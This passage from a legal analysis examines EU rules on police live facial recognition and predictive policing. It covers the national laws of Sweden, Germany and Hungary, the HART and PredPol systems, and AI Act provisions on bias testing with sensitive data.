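Sweden has used the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that the country's law took effect on 1 July 2026, after gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years. Police may use the technology to look for kidnapping and trafficking victims, missing people they believe are victims of crime, and anyone who poses an imminent risk of serious violence. They may also look for people suspected or convicted of crimes that can carry four years in prison or more. The privacy authority supervises the system.

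According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, a prosecutor or a court grants the permit. Letting prosecutors grant it could be a weak point, because the AI Act requires approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority. In a 2021 case about Estonian phone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to such data. The parliament's summary mentions the four-year threshold but not the list of offences in Annex II, which binds Swedish police regardless.

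Germany's Bundestag voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live facial recognition in special situations of danger at railway stations and other places under their control, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported. Too few members took part for the vote to be final. The Bundestag reached the necessary majority on 25 September and the upper house agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). Biometric Update describes the condition for using the technology as urgent danger to the state or an individual. The AI Act refers to threats to life or safety and to terrorist attacks, so a danger to the state that threatened nobody physically would not be enough.

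In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches, on the basis of an earlier child protection law, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine participants. Attending a banned march is a minor offence and fits none of the three exceptions, so scanning the crowd live would have been illegal. But comparing recorded pictures a few days later is a retrospective search, which the live ban does not cover, even though it gives people the same reason to stay away from the march. To prevent evasion, the Act treats a search after a short delay as live, but it does not define "short" in minutes.

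Retrospective identification would still have to be strictly necessary, and *Glukhin* suggests that fining peaceful demonstrators does not justify it. No court appears to have decided the point. In January 2026, prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, with organising the 2025 Pride march. In April the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law breached EU law in several respects, according to ma.hu's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben a Budapest Pride szervezése miatti ügyben* (2026). The prosecutors dropped the charge on 4 June. *Vége a Budapest Pride-ügynek, ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben* (Benics, 2026) reports that they did so because the provision behind the ban on Pride conflicted with EU law, a reason unrelated to facial recognition.

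### Should the ban have exceptions?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, campaigned for a full ban while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In a 2022 article in *Information Polity*, Irena Barkane called for prohibitions and a stricter approach to biometric surveillance than the Commission had proposed. Like Palmiotto and Menéndez González, supporters of a ban argue that live scanning cannot be targeted. They also fear that exceptions will spread, because a city has to install and maintain the system before an emergency happens, and a later government then needs only to change the law to use it against shoplifters or demonstrators.

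Kindt comes close to this position, suggesting bans or moratoria on live recognition unless it is strictly necessary and proportionate for important public interests that the law describes. Where the technology threatens the essence of a right such as peaceful assembly, Kindt does not want the decision left to case-by-case assessment. Hungary illustrates why, because a national authority applying the rules case by case may be the same one that wants the demonstrators' names.

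Gikay, by contrast, would regulate live recognition instead of banning it. The case for regulated use is easiest to make when a child is missing. Searching station cameras for one afternoon may save the child's life, and the system can delete everyone else's template immediately. A total ban would rule out that search as well as the Hungarian one. The Metropolitan Police's arrests are weak evidence of how often such searches would succeed, though, because EU law would not let police use live recognition to find many of the people on the force's watchlists.

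Simmler and Canova take a middle position. They call the EU's prohibition "not so strict" and its exceptions far-reaching, and would limit live use in investigations to particularly serious crimes. But they do not ask for a total ban, and they see great potential in the technology for solving crimes. In their scheme, facial recognition is forbidden until a legislature permits it in detail. This gives parliaments a real choice, but it protects people only as well as parliaments and courts do. Requiring a law does not guarantee that protection, since Hungary's parliament had passed one.

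## Does EU law protect people from predictive policing?

EU law bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on that person's profile or personality. Most predictive policing falls outside the ban because it forecasts places or combines the profile with other facts. The Law Enforcement Directive covers part of the rest, but its rule on automated decisions does not apply when an officer genuinely makes the decision.

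### Forecasts about places and scores for people

*Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (Lynskey, 2019) describes a British system of each kind. The article appeared in the *International Journal of Law in Context* while EU law still applied to the British police.

Kent Police used PredPol, American software that forecasts where crime is likely. Its developers borrowed the idea from earthquake research. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake is followed by aftershocks. The program needs only the type, place and time of past crimes. But only a fraction of crimes follow this pattern, and Lynskey reports no evaluation of whether PredPol reduced crime in Kent.

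Durham Constabulary and statisticians at the University of Cambridge developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which estimated whether someone in custody would reoffend. Custody officers could use the estimate when deciding who might join a rehabilitation programme. The developers built the tool from data on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Of its 34 predictors, 29 concerned the suspect's offending history. The others were age, gender, two forms of postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about the suspect.

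HART's accuracy was 62.8%, down from the 68.5% its developers had estimated when they built it. They had designed it to err towards overestimating risk, and the rate of the most dangerous mistake, rating a high-risk offender as low-risk, did not rise. But the rehabilitation programme was for people rated moderate-risk, so anyone wrongly rated high-risk could lose a place on it. Lynskey gives no figure for custody officers working without the tool, so the evaluation does not show whether HART improved on their judgment.

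### How police records mislead a forecast

Both kinds of system learn from police records, which include only some of the crimes people commit. In a hypothetical city, districts A and B have 100 offences each. Police patrol A twice as heavily and record 60 offences there and 30 in B. A model trained on these records rates A as twice as risky, although the two districts are equally dangerous.

| Invented figures | District A | District B | A's apparent risk compared with B's |
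|---|---|---|---|
| Offences committed | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| Offences recorded at first | 60 | 30 | 2 times |
| Offences recorded after half of B's patrols move to A | 75 | 15 | 5 times |

The last row assumes that recorded offences rise and fall in proportion to patrols. If the force instead keeps its patrols at two to one, in line with the forecast, next year's records will again show 60 and 30, and the forecast will look perfectly accurate.

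How badly this distorts a real system depends on the crime. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol, whereas police find most drug possession by searching people. A model of burglary is therefore less prone to this distortion than a model of drug offences, though it will still miss burglaries in places where people don't trust the police enough to call them.

The same problem affects scores for people. Someone who commits ten offences would have about six on record in district A but three in district B. A tool like HART, which relies mostly on offending history, would rate the person in A as more dangerous. *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, concludes that both kinds of European system it examined lead to racial and socio-economic profiling.

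### What the AI Act bans

Several EU member states have adopted predictive policing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5(1)(d) of the Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The Act's recitals list nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction by themselves.

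The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Detectives who have found stolen goods in a man's flat may therefore use software to help assess his part in the burglary, but not to flag him as a future burglar solely because he is young, in debt and lives on a particular estate.

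HART would be a harder case. Its subjects were already under arrest, but the tool used personal data to predict crimes they had not committed. A force could argue that a record of past offences consists of verifiable facts, so the score does not rest solely on profiling. If a court agreed, the system would be high-risk instead of banned, because the Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. A court would presumably require the additional facts to affect the score substantially, since otherwise a developer could escape the ban by adding one token input.

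Warso (2022) recounts in *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing* (*Technology and Regulation*) that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to go further in 2021 and prohibit such systems. They argued that having a computer classify people by their predicted behaviour offends human dignity. Two committees of the European Parliament also proposed a ban, citing the presumption of innocence.

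Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban in Article 5(1)(d) because they do not assess a particular person. If a force in the EU copied the Metropolitan Police's method of ranking hexagons on a map, the ban would not cover the ranking, even though it affects everyone who lives in a high-ranking hexagon. The ban could apply if police then used the forecast to raise the risk scores of individual residents. In the University of Turku's *‘Crime before it happens’*, Carlo Gatti criticises both the Act and the Directive for making so much depend on profiling. Police can answer that objection simply by asserting that a forecast about places is not invasive. Gatti would prefer outsiders to inspect the software and its predictive markers, which vendors often protect as trade secrets.

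### Whether data protection law applies

The Directive covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. HART's inputs and scores plainly qualify. For PredPol, Lynskey works through three judgments of the EU Court of Justice that do not fit together neatly:

- In *YS* (2014), the judges held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application did not relate to the applicant.
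- In *Breyer* (2016), they treated a changing internet address as personal data, although the website's operator needed the internet provider's help to identify the user.
- In *Nowak* (2017), they held that an examiner's comments related to the candidate through their content, purpose and effect.

A forecast could relate to the people in a hotspot under the reasoning in *Nowak*, because its purpose is to make police treat them differently. Those people could be identifiable under the reasoning in *Breyer*, because police could combine the forecast with CCTV or phone records. Lynskey concludes that the Directive probably applies. Warso is more cautious, noting that crime maps can run on aggregated statistics, which makes it harder to prove that they interfere with anyone's rights.

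The protection EU law offers may vary with the stage of the process. A record of a burglary at a particular house reveals something about the people who live there, but a shaded square on a map may not. A resident who wanted to challenge the square would first have to show that it does.

### Automated decisions under the Directive

Article 11 of the Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits, without exception, profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion.

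Lynskey considers the protection precarious. A parliament can lift the main prohibition by passing a law. The GDPR guarantees people the rights to give their view and to contest an automated decision, but Article 11 mentions neither. The Directive also does not explicitly require police to tell people about automated decisions. For forecasts about places, it is unclear whether the stigma of living in a hotspot counts as a significant effect or whether each resident must show personal harm.

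The biggest gap is again the word "solely". Durham's custody officers made the final decision, so Article 11 would not apply if they exercised real judgment. If they routinely followed the score, Lynskey would treat the decision as automated in practice. The Court of Justice has since strengthened that argument by holding in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that under the GDPR a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a police risk score, but a challenge would require evidence of how officers behave, which a suspect in custody would struggle to collect.

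The prohibition on discriminatory profiling may be more useful because it has no exception for human involvement. Lynskey, citing research by Big Brother Watch, reports that HART's postcode data came partly from the data broker Experian, whose categories included "Asian Heritage". Lynskey argues that using such data is at least indirectly discriminatory. But proving that the tool's results were discriminatory would mean comparing them across ethnic groups, which requires data on ethnicity.

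### Gallese's criticism and the search for bias

Gallese's *Predictive policing and predictive justice*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in July 2026, criticises the rules for using such data. Gallese observes that police and courts increasingly use software to profile people and predict reoffending. Outsiders know little about how developers train, test and validate this software, and research has found bias against marginalised groups. Gallese argues that the AI Act increases the danger by creating a new legal basis for processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, without appropriate safeguards. Gallese also finds gaps and inconsistencies between the Act and the Directive.

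The abstract does not name the provision, but the description best fits Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Gallese (2022), in *Predictive Justice in Light of the New AI Act Proposal*, had already made the same criticism of the Commission's draft. That draft mentioned little beyond limits on re-use, security measures and pseudonymisation. The final Act requires strict necessity and sets six conditions:

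- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the provider limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends;
- the provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data.

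Given these six conditions, Gallese's claim that safeguards are missing is too strong. The criticism would be fairer if it were about who checks compliance, because none of the conditions requires an independent body to approve the processing or requires anyone to notify the people whose data is processed.

The main reply had already appeared in the same journal. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2025) explains why deleting ethnicity from a dataset does not prevent discrimination. In a hypothetical example, an agency looks for student grant fraud using type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Together, these factors may predict ethnicity, but the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' ethnicity. HART's postcodes may also predict ethnicity. If developers were never allowed to use sensitive data, they would therefore be unable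 to discover this kind of bias.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes the exception altogether, but sensitive data cannot correct misleading crime records. Suppose most residents of district A belong to a minority. A developer who knows everyone's ethnicity can check whether the model's errors fall more heavily on that minority, but only by comparing its predictions with recorded crime. If the model predicts 60 offences in A and 30 in district B, and the police record the same numbers, the test finds no errors, even if each district actually had 100 offences. The developer would need another source, such as a survey of victims, to discover this.

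Van Bekkum also found that the exception covered providers, who develop a system or have it developed, but not deployers, who use it. It applied only to bias in the datasets used for development, and the Act never defined bias. The Digital Omnibus changed part of this in July 2026. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds an Article 4a that repeats the six conditions and extends the permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, so a police force may now run its own test on a tool it bought.

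In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised the use of sensitive data as a key concern, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated the strict necessity standard. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still counts the rules on sensitive data among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates.

The change also partly answers Gallese's complaint about coherence, because the Omnibus's recitals now link the permission to Article 10 of the Directive, which allows police to process sensitive data if EU law authorises it. But the wording remains awkward. Article 4a applies "in addition to" the Directive, yet under another article the Act does not affect the Directive "without prejudice to" Article 4a, which implies that Article 4a might affect it. The timing is also odd, because a force may already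 use ethnicity data to look for bias, but the Act's duty to examine training data for bias does not start until December 2027, and it falls on providers.

### Evidence that the forecasts work

Even an unbiased forecast could be useless, and Warso argues that police cannot meet the necessity test in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights for a new technology without evidence that it is accurate and effective. The European Court of Human Rights had not decided a case on predictive policing when Warso wrote, so Warso examined its judgments on police databases, GPS tracking and bulk interception of communications. In those judgments, the Court was unwilling to question claims that a technology was useful, which Warso calls a potential "severe blind spot".

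HART's 62.8% figure measures only accuracy. To show that the tool was effective, Durham would have had to compare reoffending among people officers selected with its help and people they selected without it. Testing software that predicts where crime will occur requires comparing similar districts, only some of which follow its advice. Recorded crime would be a poor measure of success in that comparison, because extra patrols can both prevent offences and uncover more of them.

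Applied rigidly, Warso's standard would stop police from trying anything new, since most of this evidence can come only from use. Warso suggests that the EU's AI rules should encourage research into whether the methods work, which would allow for limited trials. The Directive already partly supports the argument where a system uses sensitive data, because the Court of Justice requires police to demonstrate strict necessity, which is hard to do for a forecast they have never tested. That requirement might apply to HART because of its "Asian Heritage" category, but it probably would not apply to PredPol, which uses records of crime types, places and times.
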